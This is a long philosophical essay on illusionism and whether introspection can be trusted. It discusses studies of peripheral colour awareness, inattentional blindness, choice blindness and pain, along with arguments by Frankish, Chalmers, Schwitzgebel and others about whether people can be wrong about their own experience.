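In the other case, a real one, the philosopher Pete Mandik watched a German film while on LSD and had an intense experience of understanding what the actors were saying. He doesn't speak German, and nobody asked him what the actors had said. jacktlab argues that Mandik was wrong about his experience, because nobody can have the experience of understanding a sentence without some idea of what it means.

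A realist can reply that the feeling of understanding is separate from understanding. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, you feel that you know it, though you can't say it and may turn out not to know it. Mandik could similarly have had a real feeling of understanding without understanding anything. Scott Alexander made the same kind of argument about hunger, but here it has some independent support, because in everyday life people sometimes feel that they know things they don't.

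### Taking the colour out of a scene

Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested what people notice when they look around freely. Their 160 volunteers wore virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes, and each person explored five filmed scenes, such as an orchestra rehearsal, for 20 seconds apiece. Seven seconds into the last scene, the colour began to fade everywhere except in a circle around the point where the person was looking. The circle moved with the person's eyes. Five seconds later, everything outside it was black and white, and it stayed that way for the remaining eight seconds.

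The experimenters then asked four questions, starting with whether the person had noticed anything strange and ending with whether anything had been different about the colours. They counted as unaware only people who answered "no" every time and said the same after seeing what had happened.

| Radius of the coloured circle | People who did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
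| 32.5° | 83% |

A circle with a radius of 10 degrees covers less than 5% of a person's normal field of view. Yet when the experimenters showed people the change again and pointed it out, everyone could see it clearly, so their eyes were able to detect it. In a second experiment, 20 people tried to catch the colour disappearing, and on average they still missed it when the coloured circle's radius was more than about 37.5 degrees.

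Cohen and colleagues conclude that our sense of a richly coloured visual world is largely incorrect. People may have believed that the trees at the edge of the scene looked green when they looked grey, or no particular colour. Their beliefs about their experience would then be false. Or the brain may have filled in the colour, so that the trees went on looking green. People would then be wrong about the trees but right about how they looked. Cohen and colleagues mention filling-in as a possible explanation but say that it is very hard to test, because someone may know that a tree is green without experiencing green.

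People might also have noticed the change and forgotten it before anyone asked. Cohen and colleagues admit that their experiment can't rule this out, but they think it would be surprising for someone to see the colour vanish from over 95% of her visual world and forget it immediately.

In a small follow-up, *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether memory plays a part. Twelve people studied five scenes in virtual reality. Before turning their heads towards part of a scene, six of them saw the neighbouring part and the other six saw only grey. The view they turned to had colour only in the middle. Those who had seen the neighbouring part noticed the missing colour 33% of the time, and the others never did. The researchers suggest that memory of familiar places supports our impression of a colourful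 world. But if memory simply filled in the missing colour, those who had seen the neighbouring part should have noticed the loss less often than the others. With only six people in each group, the result may not replicate.

### When people say they saw nothing

In a 1999 experiment, people watched a video and counted how often a basketball team passed the ball. About half of them failed to report a woman in a gorilla suit who walked through the game. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and most have concluded that these people were not aware of the gorilla at all.

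In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested that conclusion on about 25,000 people. In their first experiment, people judged which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared on the left or right for a fifth of a second. When the researchers asked whether anything unusual had appeared, 28.6% said "no". The researchers then told them about the line and asked them to guess which side it had been on. If these people had seen nothing, about half should have guessed correctly, but 63.6% did.

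If everyone who said "no" either knew the side or guessed blindly, about 27% of them must have known it. Nartker and colleagues think it more likely that awareness comes in degrees and that many people had a faint impression of the line. In a larger experiment, even the 204 people who said they were highly confident they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

Someone with a faint impression might say "no" because she is unsure whether what she saw counted as unusual, or because she worries that the experimenter will think she wasn't concentrating on the cross. To measure this reluctance, Nartker and colleagues also put the question to people who had been shown nothing extra. In their biggest experiment, people counted how often white squares bounced off the sides of a box, and for most of them an orange or green shape also crossed the screen for five seconds. Of the people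 shown the extra shape, 71% said they noticed something, compared with 7.3% (after a small statistical correction) of those who weren't shown it.

Signal detection theory uses these two percentages to separate people's sensitivity, *d′*, from their bias, *c*. The function *z* converts each percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(0.71) is about 0.55 and *z*(0.073) is about −1.45:

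- *d′* = 0.55 − (−1.45) = 2.00
- *c* = −½ × (0.55 + (−1.45)) = 0.45

A *d′* of zero would mean people could not tell whether there was a shape. A *c* of zero would mean they favoured neither answer, and a positive *c* means they leaned towards "no". So as a group, people were underreporting what they had noticed.

In this experiment, people who said they had noticed nothing did only slightly better than chance on the shape's colour (*d′* = 0.12) and form (0.23), equivalent to about 52 and 55 correct answers out of 100. They were no better than chance at saying which side the shape had been on. Many of them may have seen nothing at all.

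This makes inattentional blindness weaker evidence of introspective error than it first appears. If someone faintly saw the red line but said "no" out of caution, her answer was wrong, but her belief may have been correct. If her brain registered the line unconsciously, as some researchers would say, she was right that she had no experience of it. Nartker and colleagues favor faint conscious awareness as the explanation, though they call that conclusion tentative. The clearest candidates for a false belief are the people who said "no" with high confidence, if any of them did faintly experience the line. But the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, which is not quite the same as asking what they had experienced.

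Nartker and colleagues also criticise the questions that Cohen and colleagues asked. Someone who has already answered "no" may not want to take it back when asked a more pointed question. Some people who denied noticing the missing colour could therefore have been cautious, though caution doesn't easily explain why they were so astonished when they saw the effect again.

### Defending a choice you did not make

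In the first experiment on choice blindness, people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the woman they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but in three of the 15 trials he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people failed to detect 87% of the swaps at the time. Some justified their choice by mentioning features that only the face they had not chosen had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons people gave for choices they had not made were no less certain, specific or emotional than their reasons for real ones.

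More recent evidence suggests that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer, and swapped the result in eight of 30 trials. People mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the swaps, people picked out 84% of the swapped pairs from a sheet, including most of the ones they had not mentioned. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment, and nine of them said they had assumed it was part of the study.

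The researchers also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened more after a swap even when the person went on to defend the wrong photograph. A wider pupil doesn't prove that the person consciously noticed anything, but together with the later identifications, it suggests a good explanation for many of these cases: people noticed the swap and didn't say so.

Noticing a swap without mentioning it explains fewer of the unmentioned swaps when the photographs are harder to tell apart. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces. They mentioned 60% of the swaps, but later identified only 20 of the 68 they had not mentioned. The original experiment also used faces, but swapped them with a card trick, which may fool more people than a computer does if it is convincing. So Grassi and colleagues have shown that choice blindness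 is less common than it seemed, but not that it never happens.

Even the people who were truly fooled need not have been wrong about any present experience. They could see how the face in their hands looked, but they were wrong about which face they had chosen a few seconds earlier, and why. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had already argued in 1977 that people often invent plausible explanations for their own choices. Schwitzgebel, who is far more pessimistic about introspection than most philosophers, thinks this is a separate matter from whether people are wrong about their present experience. A man may not know why he picked a pair of socks, but that doesn't show that he is wrong about how they look to him.

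### A patient who misnamed colours

In 1966 Norman Geschwind and Michael Fusillo described a patient who gave wrong names for the colours he saw and could not pick out a colour when someone named it. But he could sort coloured objects without error, match colours to each other, and say what colour a banana is without being shown one. He never answered "I don't know" and was unaware that anything was wrong. jacktlab quotes their description from Dennett's essay *Quining Qualia*.

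jacktlab challenges realists to describe the patient's experience without saying that he was wrong about it. They can make a reasonable attempt. His sorting suggests that colours looked normal to him, and his conversation suggests that he knew what colour words meant. What failed was the connection between the two, so when he saw red, the wrong word came out. He also had a false belief about his own abilities, since he thought that he was naming the colours correctly.

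It is harder to say what he believed when he called something red "green". If he would have insisted that it looked green to him, he seems to have had a false belief about his experience. But he would also have put it in a pile with the other red things, as someone would if he knew it looked red to him. There may be no single answer to what he believed. If so, his case isn't a clear example of a false belief about experience, though it does show that a sincere report can be completely wrong.

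### Echoes and dreams

Some of Schwitzgebel's examples come from the history of psychology. Many blind people can sense a wall before they touch it, and some used to say that they felt it as a light pressure on their faces. In the 1940s, psychologists at Cornell University had blind people and blindfolded people walk towards obstacles. Covering the walkers' faces made little difference, but with their ears blocked they walked straight into the obstacles, because they had been using echoes.

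The people who thought they felt pressure were certainly wrong about how they detected walls, but it is less clear whether they were wrong about their experience. They may have heard faint changes in sound and mistaken them for touch. Or the echoes may have produced a real feeling of pressure, in which case they were wrong only about its cause. Schwitzgebel stresses that misunderstanding an ability is different from misunderstanding an experience. He and Michael Gordon argued in 2000 that sighted people can also hear the shape and distance of silent objects to some extent, although most would deny having any such experience.

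Schwitzgebel's best-known example is about dreams. In 1942 a psychologist asked 277 American college students how often they saw colours in their dreams, and about 71% answered "rarely" or "never". When Schwitzgebel asked students the same question in 2001, only about 18% gave those answers. In *Why did we think we dreamed in black and white?*, he points out that writers before the rise of scientific psychology, including Aristotle and Descartes, generally assumed that dreams have colour. The belief in black-and-white dreams was popular when most films and photographs were black and white, and it faded as colour ones became common.

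Schwitzgebel thinks black-and-white films are more likely to have changed what people believed about their dreams than what they dreamed, perhaps because people were comparing dreams with films. He also suggests that both generations could be wrong. Dreams may leave most colours unspecified, just as a novelist can describe a chair without giving it any colour, even grey.

If he is right, millions of people were wrong about an experience they had every night. But they answered from memory while awake, and most people remember very little of most dreams. The example is therefore better evidence about memory and the influence of popular theories than about introspecting an experience as it happens.

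In the interview *Relocating dreams on the conceptual map*, Jennifer Windt agrees with Schwitzgebel that changing opinions about colour in dreams raise the question of how well we know our dreams, and conscious experience in general. But *Reporting dream experience* (Windt 2013) argues that general scepticism about dream reports fails. She thinks we should trust reports given soon after the dream and in the right conditions. Researchers can arrange this by waking people in a sleep laboratory and asking carefully worded questions. A student who ticks "rarely" on a questionnaire, by contrast, is summing up years of dreams that he has mostly forgotten.

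Windt's justification for trusting even the best reports is less clear. Researchers can check a dream against something outside the dreamer's mind only in unusual cases. According to *Cartesian Epistemology without Cartesian Dreams* (2018), a commentary on her later book, Windt treats the reliability of dream reports as an assumption that dream research can't do without. This assumption may be sensible for research, but it would not persuade someone who doubts that dreams are experiences at all.

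### Which reports deserve more trust

Schwitzgebel accepts that it is hard to be wrong about having an experience of red while looking straight at a bright red object in good light, but he thinks most of our experience is less obvious. For example, his wife can sometimes tell from his face that he is angry about doing the dishes, even when he has sincerely looked for anger in himself and found none.

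Philosophers are no better at reporting their own experience. At a seminar in 2002, professional philosophers spent a week discussing whether thinking has a felt quality of its own, beyond mental images, inner speech and feelings such as confidence. At the end, 17 said that it does and eight disagreed. Unless their minds were very different, some of them seem to have been badly wrong about something they experienced all the time.

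Bayne thinks that many of these failures have less worrying explanations. The philosophers may have disagreed about how broadly to apply the term "phenomenal consciousness". Emotions such as boredom and irritation may blend into one another, in which case a person who can't say which she feels isn't missing anything. But he concedes that people probably do make mistakes about mental images. If you picture the front of your house, for example, you may find it surprisingly hard to say whether the door in your image had a colour before you thought about its colour.

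Schwitzgebel complains that judging introspection only by vivid pains and bright colours "rigs the game". Bayne agrees, but replies that judging it only by the hard cases does too. He suggests that some cases are easier partly because a judgement about the world supports the judgement about experience, which he calls "scaffolded". For example, a woman who looks at a tomato is inclined to judge both that there is a red tomato in front of her and that she is having an experience of one. If she only imagines a tomato, her judgement about the image has no such support.

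This suggests two rough rules for deciding which reports to trust. A report about a single experience happening now deserves more trust than a generalisation about what someone's experience is usually like. A report also deserves more trust when it fits what the person can do, as when someone says that two shades look different and can reliably sort them. Bayne points out that if poor performance counts against a report, good performance should count in its favour.

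Even if people sort colours well, that doesn't show that their experience has a felt quality, since strong illusionists expect them to do just as well without one.

### From wrong details to no experience

jacktlab thinks mistakes about detail make it more plausible that we are wrong about having felt qualities at all. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. People believe in felt qualities mainly because introspection seems to reveal them.
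2. Introspection can be wrong about experience, even about something as basic as colour.
3. When it is wrong, the person often can't tell by introspecting.
4. So the fact that introspection seems to reveal felt qualities does not make it certain that there are any.

He once thought it nearly certain that felt qualities exist. Now he leans towards illusionism or "qualia quietism", roughly the view that the word "qualia" is too unclear for claims about qualia to be true or false. He still describes himself as uncertain.

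One of his commenters replied that the argument undermines itself, because a person must be having an experience to misjudge its colour. Someone who mistakes grey for red has confused one felt quality with another rather than invented felt qualities out of nothing.

This is how a realist would describe the mistake. An illusionist like Shabasson would say instead that she has misreported which brain state she is in. The card demonstration fits both descriptions, so it can't refute realism by itself, and using it as evidence of error doesn't assume that realism is true.

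The realist's better reply is that being wrong about the details of something is usually no reason to doubt that it exists. Ancient astronomers badly underestimated the distance to the Sun, but they were right that it existed. Likewise, people who misjudge the edges of their visual experience still seem to be right that it has felt qualities, unless something else is wrong with that belief.

Sometimes, though, errors of detail are a sign that the thing described doesn't exist. In the late nineteenth century, astronomers drew maps of long, straight canals on Mars. Their maps disagreed, and there turned out to be no canals. The disagreements were a reason for suspicion, but the matter was settled by better observation and an explanation of how the eye can join faint, scattered markings into lines. Illusionists have proposed explanations of why people believe in felt qualities, but so far these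 are speculative, and nobody has a better way of observing experience that could show whether those qualities exist.

A realist might also say that people can be wrong about which experience they are having, but never about whether they are having one. Anton's syndrome makes this distinction harder to defend. People with the condition are blind from brain damage but insist that they can see, and may describe a room they have never seen. They may be mistaking vivid mental images for sight. But if some of them have no visual experience at all, they are wrong about whether they are having a whole kind of experience. The realist can still say that they are experiencing something, such as sounds. She then has to explain why people can be wrong about whether they are having any particular kind of experience, but not about whether they are having any experience at all.

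She can point to how people discover the mistakes. Researchers find out that a patient is wrong about whether he can see because he bumps into furniture, and Schwitzgebel's volunteers changed their minds about the desk because they paid closer attention. Nothing similar could reveal that a person has no felt qualities, since the person would behave the same way and closer attention would only produce the same belief again. The recorded errors are therefore all of a kind we can detect, which excludes a mistake about felt qualities as a whole.

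So experiments like these can't show that the belief in felt qualities is false. That doesn't make the belief true, since an undetectable error wouldn't show up in the experiments either. Despite his pessimism, Schwitzgebel doesn't argue that the belief is false. He sees no reason why a malicious neurosurgeon couldn't make someone judge that she is experiencing red when she isn't. But he allows that being conscious at all may be the one fact about their experience that people know infallibly.

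## Whether seeming to be in pain is already being in pain

Many philosophers accept the no-gap principle, the view that there is no difference between appearance and reality in experience, so anyone who seems to themselves to be in pain is in pain. We can say that a straight stick half under water only looks bent, but it sounds much stranger to say that a toothache only seems to hurt.

Saul Kripke gave a well-known version of the view that seeming to be in pain is being in pain in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Heat can exist when nobody feels it, and a person can feel heat when nothing near her is hot. Kripke thought pain is different, because anything that feels like pain is pain. He used this to argue that pain is not a brain state. In 1997 John Searle used the same idea against Dennett. Frankish quotes Searle's claim that for consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality".

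If they are right, illusionism seems to refute itself. An illusion of pain would hurt, and if it hurt, it would be pain. Maung (2023), in *The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgement and the Case Against Illusionism*, quotes a general version from the philosopher William Seager:

1. If consciousness is an illusion, it merely seems to exist.
2. If anything seems to exist, that seeming is a state of consciousness.
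3. So consciousness exists.

Tallis, in *The Illusion of Illusionism*, invites anyone who doubts this to try doubting a toothache while having one.

Some philosophers also accept the reverse principle, that anyone who is in pain seems to herself to be in pain. Thomas Reid wrote in 1785 that a pain nobody feels does not exist. The argument against illusionism doesn't depend on this principle, but much of the evidence about real pain bears on it.

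### Two senses of "seems"

People use "seems" in more than one way. Maung's example is someone who says it seems incredible that a glass of water holds more molecules than the observable universe has stars. She is reporting a judgement, and there need be no particular way that the incredibility looks or feels to her. So "it seems to her that she is in pain" could mean either of these:

- **Experiential sense:** she is having an experience that feels like pain.
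- **Cognitive sense:** she represents herself as having such an experience, for example by being strongly inclined to judge that she is.

Frankish agrees that the no-gap principle is true in the experiential sense, but only trivially, since it then means that anyone who has an experience that feels like pain has an experience that feels like pain. Illusionists use "seems" in the cognitive sense. They think people mistakenly represent themselves as having felt qualities. If "seems" is used this way, the second step of Seager's argument needs support, because a representation or judgement might not be a conscious experience.

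Many people mistakenly judge that their visual experience is detailed all the way to the edges, and they can do so without having detailed experience there. Strong illusionists say that people make the same sort of mistake about all their experience. Chalmers thinks illusionism is false, but he accepts that it is coherent because people can make mistakes like the one about vision.

Another argument for the no-gap principle starts from how people retreat when challenged. A woman who says there is a green patch on the wall can fall back on "there seems to be a green patch". If someone challenges that too, it would be odd for her to retreat further to "there seems to seem to be a green patch". She has apparently already been as cautious as anyone could be.

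Frankish thinks this is partly right, because we have no everyday procedure for correcting a sincere and attentive report of how things seem. But being cautious about the wall does not make her an authority on her own mind. If "there seems to be a green patch" means only that she is inclined to judge that there is one, she has claimed less than before. If it means that her experience has a green felt quality, she has made a new claim about her experience, which could be false even if it is safer than her claim about the wall.

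"Seems to seem" can sometimes make sense. When jacktlab held playing cards at the edge of his vision, he could have said that his peripheral vision had seemed to look coloured until he checked.

Frankish accepts a weaker version of the principle. He agrees that even careful introspection would reveal no difference between accurately representing oneself as having a felt pain and doing so inaccurately. This explains why people couldn't detect the mistake in themselves, but it doesn't show that they never make it.

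### Whether the illusion must have a feel of its own

A critic may say that a mere representation of pain could never be as vivid as pain seems. To create a convincing illusion, introspection would have to present the pain in a way that itself felt painful. The illusionist would then have explained away one felt quality by relying on another.

Frankish denies that the introspective representation needs a feel. In his view, what it represents depends on what causes it or on what it does in the mind. Pereboom argues instead that an illusionist can admit that the representation also appears to have a feel, and say that this appearance is a further misrepresentation.

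Pereboom argues that this does not require an endless series of illusions, each depending on another, though it seems to. The series could stop because a woman who attends to her pain isn't usually attending to her own act of introspection, so nothing about that act has to appear to her. If she does attend to it, a further representation can misrepresent it, but the series will soon end because she will make only a few such acts of attention.

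Tallis would reject this from the start, because he thinks nothing counts as a representation unless someone is conscious of it. He says a reflection of a cloud in a puddle represents the cloud only when a conscious person looks at it. He may be right about reflections, but people with blindsight can often point to things they say they can't see. The natural explanation is that their brains represent where those things are without any visual experience of them.

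### Critics who think the answer changes the subject

In *Illusionism's discontent*, Balog thinks Frankish has only redefined his terms. Frankish says that an experience is like something for a person if she represents it to herself. Balog replies that this is just an odd way of talking about functions and representations, and that we learn nothing new about experience from it. Either a representation of hurting doesn't hurt, in which case it isn't what anyone was asking about, or it does, and Frankish has reintroduced felt qualities without saying so.

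Balog also accuses Frankish of making incompatible claims. He says that if we knew everything about our sensory states, their effects and our introspective access to them, we could not clearly imagine a creature that had all this but lacked an inner life like ours. Yet part of his case for illusionism is that zombies seem conceivable. He can avoid the contradiction by saying that zombies would share our inner life and lack only felt qualities, but this supports Balog's complaint that he is using familiar words in an unfamiliar sense.

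Balog also worries about how anyone could represent a felt quality if nothing had ever had one. People can build the concept of a unicorn out of concepts of real things, but she thinks the concept of how a pain feels is too simple and direct to build that way. So the concept would either pick out a felt quality only by a miracle or be meaningless. Frankish offers his comparison with a séance spectator who talks about ectoplasm as the beginning of an answer, and he admits that illusionists still have a lot of work to do here.

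Maung objects that explaining why people judge that they have experiences does not show that the judgement is false. He argues that a newborn baby is conscious but too young to have beliefs about its own experience, so it can't be under the illusion that it is conscious. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Siewert. If the light on a white box slowly turns red, a person may go on judging that the box is white even though it now looks different to her.

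An illusionist can accommodate both examples by saying that the baby has pains and other sensory states but no false beliefs about them, and that the person's visual system registers the reddening light while her opinion of the box stays the same. Someone who adds that the baby's pains have felt qualities is assuming that illusionism is false. But Maung's general point is still correct, so illusionists need a further reason to reject the belief, such as the claim that felt qualities could not fit into the physical world.

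Maung's stronger objection is that there would be nothing it is like to have a purely cognitive seeming. Siewert compares someone with blindsight to someone with very blurred eyesight. Their judgements about an object might be equally crude, but the object *looks* some way only to the person with blurred sight. An illusionist can point to other differences. Experimenters usually have to prompt people with blindsight to guess, whereas someone with blurred sight uses what she sees without prompting and can introspect her visual states. Maung would reply that none of these differences amounts to an object looking blurred, which is where he and the illusionist disagree.

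A person can find illusionism coherent and still be unable to see how it could be true. In *Why I am not (yet) an illusionist*, jacktlab describes giving up his belief in a deep kind of personal identity after he understood why people would believe in it even if it didn't exist. He could not do the same for felt qualities, because his sense of having them itself seemed to be one. In a June 2026 update, he put the probability of illusionism at about 60% and said it would be higher if not for this difficulty.

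### Higher-order theories and the pain that isn't there

Higher-order theories of consciousness are a middle position. On these theories, a mental state is conscious only if the person represents herself as being in it. In David Rosenthal's version, she does this by having a thought about the state, usually without noticing the thought. What the experience is like for her depends on how the thought describes the state, even if the description is wrong. She can therefore be mistaken about which state she is in, but not about what it is like for her.

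Giustina and Kriegel think the dental patient who mistakes the feeling of the drill for pain is misclassifying a feeling of pressure. Rosenthal has discussed a similar patient, whose nerves are numb and who mistakes a mixture of vibration and fear for pain. He thinks that what it is like for this patient is what it is like to be in pain, because the patient represents his own state as pain.

William Lycan, whose theory uses a kind of inner perception instead of a thought, thinks the word "pain" is ambiguous. He explains, in a passage quoted in *Unfelt pain* (Reuter and Sytsma, 2018), that "pain" sometimes means only a representation of damage to the body, which a distracted person may not notice. At other times it means that representation together with the person's awareness of it, and then "unfelt pain" is a contradiction.

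These theories face an awkward case when a higher-order thought is about a mental state that doesn't exist. Suppose a woman has the thought that she is in pain, but there is no pain state in her. According to Rosenthal, what it is like for her is the same as if the pain were there.

Ned Block argued in 2011 that this makes the theory contradict itself. If there is something it is like for the woman, she is having a conscious experience, so she should be in some conscious state. But the theory says that a state is conscious only if she has a suitable thought about it. The pain can't be conscious because it doesn't exist, and the thought isn't conscious either because she has no further thought about it.

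Rosenthal replied that a conscious state is simply a state that a person appears to herself to be in. People can appear to themselves to be in states that don't exist, just as they can seem to see daggers that aren't there. He sees no contradiction in this because he takes consciousness to be a matter of how a person's mental life appears to her.

This makes the theory consistent but brings it very close to illusionism. On both views, the woman represents herself as being in pain when she has no such pain. Rosenthal thinks this representation is enough for there to be something it is like for her, whereas a strong illusionist thinks it only makes her believe there is. Frankish thinks that higher-order theories are plausible mainly as explanations of that belief, and that their supporters confuse representing a felt quality with having one. Block's objection leaves Rosenthal with the similarly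 hard task of explaining why a thought about a pain that doesn't exist should be like anything, when most thoughts about pain don't hurt.

### Cold rods and unnoticed wounds

A laboratory experiment resembles the philosophers' story about someone who expects a burn and touches something cold. In *The context of a noxious stimulus affects the pain it evokes*, Moseley and Arntz describe placing a −20°C rod on people's hands for half a second, along with a red or blue visual cue. Red suggested that the rod was hot, and blue that it was cold.

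People rated the rod as hot after the red cue and cold after the blue one, a difference of about 5.5 points on an 11-point scale. They also rated the pain about 3 points more intense and 3.5 points more unpleasant after the red cue. *The meaning of pain influences its experienced intensity* (2004) reports a similar result from 31 students who felt a very cold metal bar on their necks. Those who thought the bar was hot said it hurt more.

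Moseley and Arntz conclude that the meaning of the rod changed people's experience. If so, people were wrong about the rod but may have been right about how much it hurt, which is consistent with the no-gap principle. However, the experiments measured what people said, so the cue might instead have changed how they classified an unchanged sensation, which is how Chalmers explains the cold-for-hot case. And since a rod that cold is painful anyway, neither experiment shows that someone can seem to be in pain when she isn't in pain at all.

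Cases of injured people who feel nothing test Reid's principle instead. When a sniper shot George Orwell during the Spanish Civil War, his broken right arm didn't start to hurt until some time later. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought a person too distracted to be aware of a headache isn't in pain during that time. Armstrong thought a state could be just like pain except that the person was unaware of it, and that we would have every reason to call it pain. Orwell's story fits both views, since both allow that his arm was badly damaged and that he felt nothing at first. Even if Armstrong is right that pain can go unnoticed, this is of little use to illusionists, who need a case where someone seems to be in pain but isn't.

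Pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage usually around the insula, might look like a better example. According to a review of Nikola Grahek's *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, patients can say where a pain is and when it starts and stops, but they show no distress and don't try to avoid it. On the standard interpretation, they feel pain without the part that normally makes it unpleasant. Duval and Klein (2025) defend this interpretation against two critics, but they think the dispute can't end until researchers settle how to classify the condition.

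If the standard interpretation is correct, a patient who says she is in pain is right, even though she doesn't mind it. If it is wrong, she may be applying the word "pain" to a sensation that used to accompany pain but isn't pain itself. Either way, she isn't obviously mistaken about how things feel to her. The condition suggests that pain has parts that can occur separately, so there may be no simple answer to whether she seems to be in pain.

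### What people say about unfelt pain

Philosophers often support the no-gap principle by saying that it is part of the ordinary idea of pain. Sytsma and Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Pain* cites, as an example, Hilary Putnam's statement that nobody can have a "pain hallucination". Christopher Hill reported that everyone he asked was inclined to dismiss as absurd the idea that an injured soldier could have a severe pain without being conscious of it.

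Reuter and Sytsma put cases like this to more than 1,600 native English speakers in 17 studies. These are some of the results:

| Case or question | People asked | Accepted an unfelt pain |
|---|---|---|
| A badly injured patient is absorbed in a film or a book and is aware of no pain. | 31 | 90% |
| A woman with a burned hand takes a painkiller and says it doesn't hurt. | 67 | 67% |
| Injured soldiers say they feel no pain until the battle is over. | 57 | 70% |
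| A soldier with a leg wound says he feels no pain, and dies soon afterwards. | 97 | 67% |
| "Is it possible to have a pain that is not felt?" | 64 | 61% |

They also describe earlier surveys about illusory pain, which matter more for illusionism. Almost two-thirds of the people in one survey accepted that someone could hallucinate a pain. In another, more than 80% accepted that people can be under an illusion about how intense a pain is, and more than 70% accepted the same about its location.

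When Reuter and Sytsma asked 204 people how many pains are felt, the most common answer was "all", chosen by 46%. But Hill and Putnam were wrong if they thought hardly anyone would disagree with them.

It is less clear that these people were disagreeing about experience. Reuter and Sytsma suspect that most people think of a pain as a condition of the injured part of the body. Someone who thinks this way can easily believe that a pain in her hand is still there after she takes a painkiller, or that she could feel a pain in a hand that has nothing wrong with it. *Pain Priors, Polyeidism, and Predictive Power* discusses evidence against the idea that people think of pain as purely bodily. Park (2017) argues in *Pain, Perception, and the Appearance-Reality Distinction* that pains represent damage to the body, which allows for misleading pains in a similar way.

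A defender of the no-gap principle can accept all this and drop the word "pain" from the principle. She can say instead that nobody could seem to have a *painful feeling* without having one, a claim the surveys did not cover.

### People feel pain

Chalmers doesn't need the no-gap principle to reject illusionism. He offers an argument modelled on one by the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held up his hands to prove that the external world exists:

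1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. Nobody would feel pain if strong illusionism were true.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

An illusionist can reply with Kammerer's two meanings of "pain". If feeling pain is only being in the physical state that introspection tracks, the second premise is false. If it requires a felt quality, the second premise is true, but the illusionist rejects the first premise.

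Chalmers thinks illusionists should say openly that nobody feels pain, as he thinks Dennett did in 1978. In his view, it is obvious to someone with a burned hand that it hurts, in the sense that involves a felt quality. An illusionist who admits that the hand hurts in this sense has to explain why brain processes come with such a feeling, which is the hard problem that illusionism was supposed to remove.

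Chalmers then imagines the argument continuing. The illusionist says that obvious claims can be false, and that his theory predicts people will find it obvious that they feel pain. The realist agrees about the prediction, but says her evidence is that people feel pain, not that she finds it obvious. "If you were right, being me would be nothing like this," she says. The illusionist answers that if "this" means how being her *seems*, then being her is nothing like this.

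Chalmers thinks the realist is right, though he admits that the illusionist has the more interesting side and that the realist can appear to be merely insisting on her view. Kammerer's complaint that the first premise begs the question is not decisive, because an argument like Moore's doesn't need support that an opponent would accept. Balog similarly argues that we could reasonably reject a theory that denied the existence of the external world, even though it might in a certain sense fit our evidence.

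The best explanation of Moore's certainty about his hands includes his hands, so the comparison with Moore would be weaker if illusionists could fully explain people's certainty about pain without mentioning felt qualities. So far their explanations are speculative, and a person with a toothache can reasonably be surer of the toothache than of any of these explanations. Chalmers thinks neither side has a fully satisfactory answer to the charge of absurdity, and that illusionists still have to explain how a mind without phenomenal consciousness could be like *this*.

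### Whether suffering would still matter

The philosopher Galen Strawson draws a moral conclusion from the second premise. He says that if illusionists are right, there is no suffering, and nobody has ever really caused anyone any pain.

Frankish replied in 2024 that illusionists don't deny that pain exists. If someone punches him on the nose, he enters a state he dislikes very much, and that state is an example of what everyone calls pain. He denies only that pain has an "irreducibly subjective" aspect, which science could never describe and only the sufferer can know. Similarly, Hippocrates accepted that people had seizures but denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction.

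This makes Frankish's view sound milder than the one Chalmers attacks, since many physicalists who believe in felt qualities would deny the same thing. But Frankish doubts that these physicalists have a stable position of their own.

Kammerer, an illusionist, raised a subtler problem. He imagined a man, Piotr, who wakes every night and spends an hour in excruciating pain, unable to move or speak. By morning he has forgotten it, and it has no lasting effect. The hour still seems terrible, and Kammerer thinks this is because of how it feels. He then imagined that Piotr has a zombie twin, who goes through a physically identical hour with no felt qualities. Kammerer accepts that the twin's hour is also bad, but thinks it would be an "amazing coincidence" if it were exactly as bad as Piotr's. If illusionism is true, everyone who has ever been in pain was in the twin's position, so illusionists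 may have to revise their view of how bad pain is.

Frankish answers that when he imagines Piotr's pain, he remembers the worst pain he has ever had and adds the thought that it is irreducibly subjective. If illusionism is true, the pain he remembers was a physical state of the same kind as the twin's, so he has imagined the same state twice and described it differently. He thinks the twin's pain seems less bad only because people imagine it as a few desires and judgements, when the real state would be enormously complex.

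Frankish then tries to imagine the felt quality without any of the usual reactions. Piotr would not be tense or afraid. He would have no trouble thinking about pleasant things, no wish for the pain to stop, and no belief that he was in pain. Frankish can't imagine that this would be excruciating. If anything, he thinks it would be worse to have all the reactions without the felt quality.

On his own account, pain is bad because of those reactions. It takes over a person's attention, disturbs her thoughts, and leaves her helpless, anxious and desperate for relief. He thinks this state is bad in itself, not only because of what it leads to.

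People with pain asymbolia don't react to pain with distress, and it seems much less bad for them, which fits this account. But a realist can explain this equally well by saying that they lack a felt unpleasantness. She will also point out that Frankish means "anxious" and "desperate" in a purely functional sense, and she may not see why anxiety that nobody feels should matter. Frankish would say that she is again picturing something much simpler than real anxiety.

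His reply answers Strawson's charge. Strawson assumes that a state without felt qualities could not be suffering, and illusionists deny this. Someone who becomes an illusionist can keep giving painkillers to people with toothache for the same reason as before, because those people are in a terrible state and badly want it to stop.

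## Whether any mind could know its experience without risk of error

Even if nobody had ever been wrong about their own pain, a critic could ask whether people had merely been lucky. Some illusionists think every belief about experience carries some risk of error because of how brains have to form such beliefs.

### From a burned hand to a report

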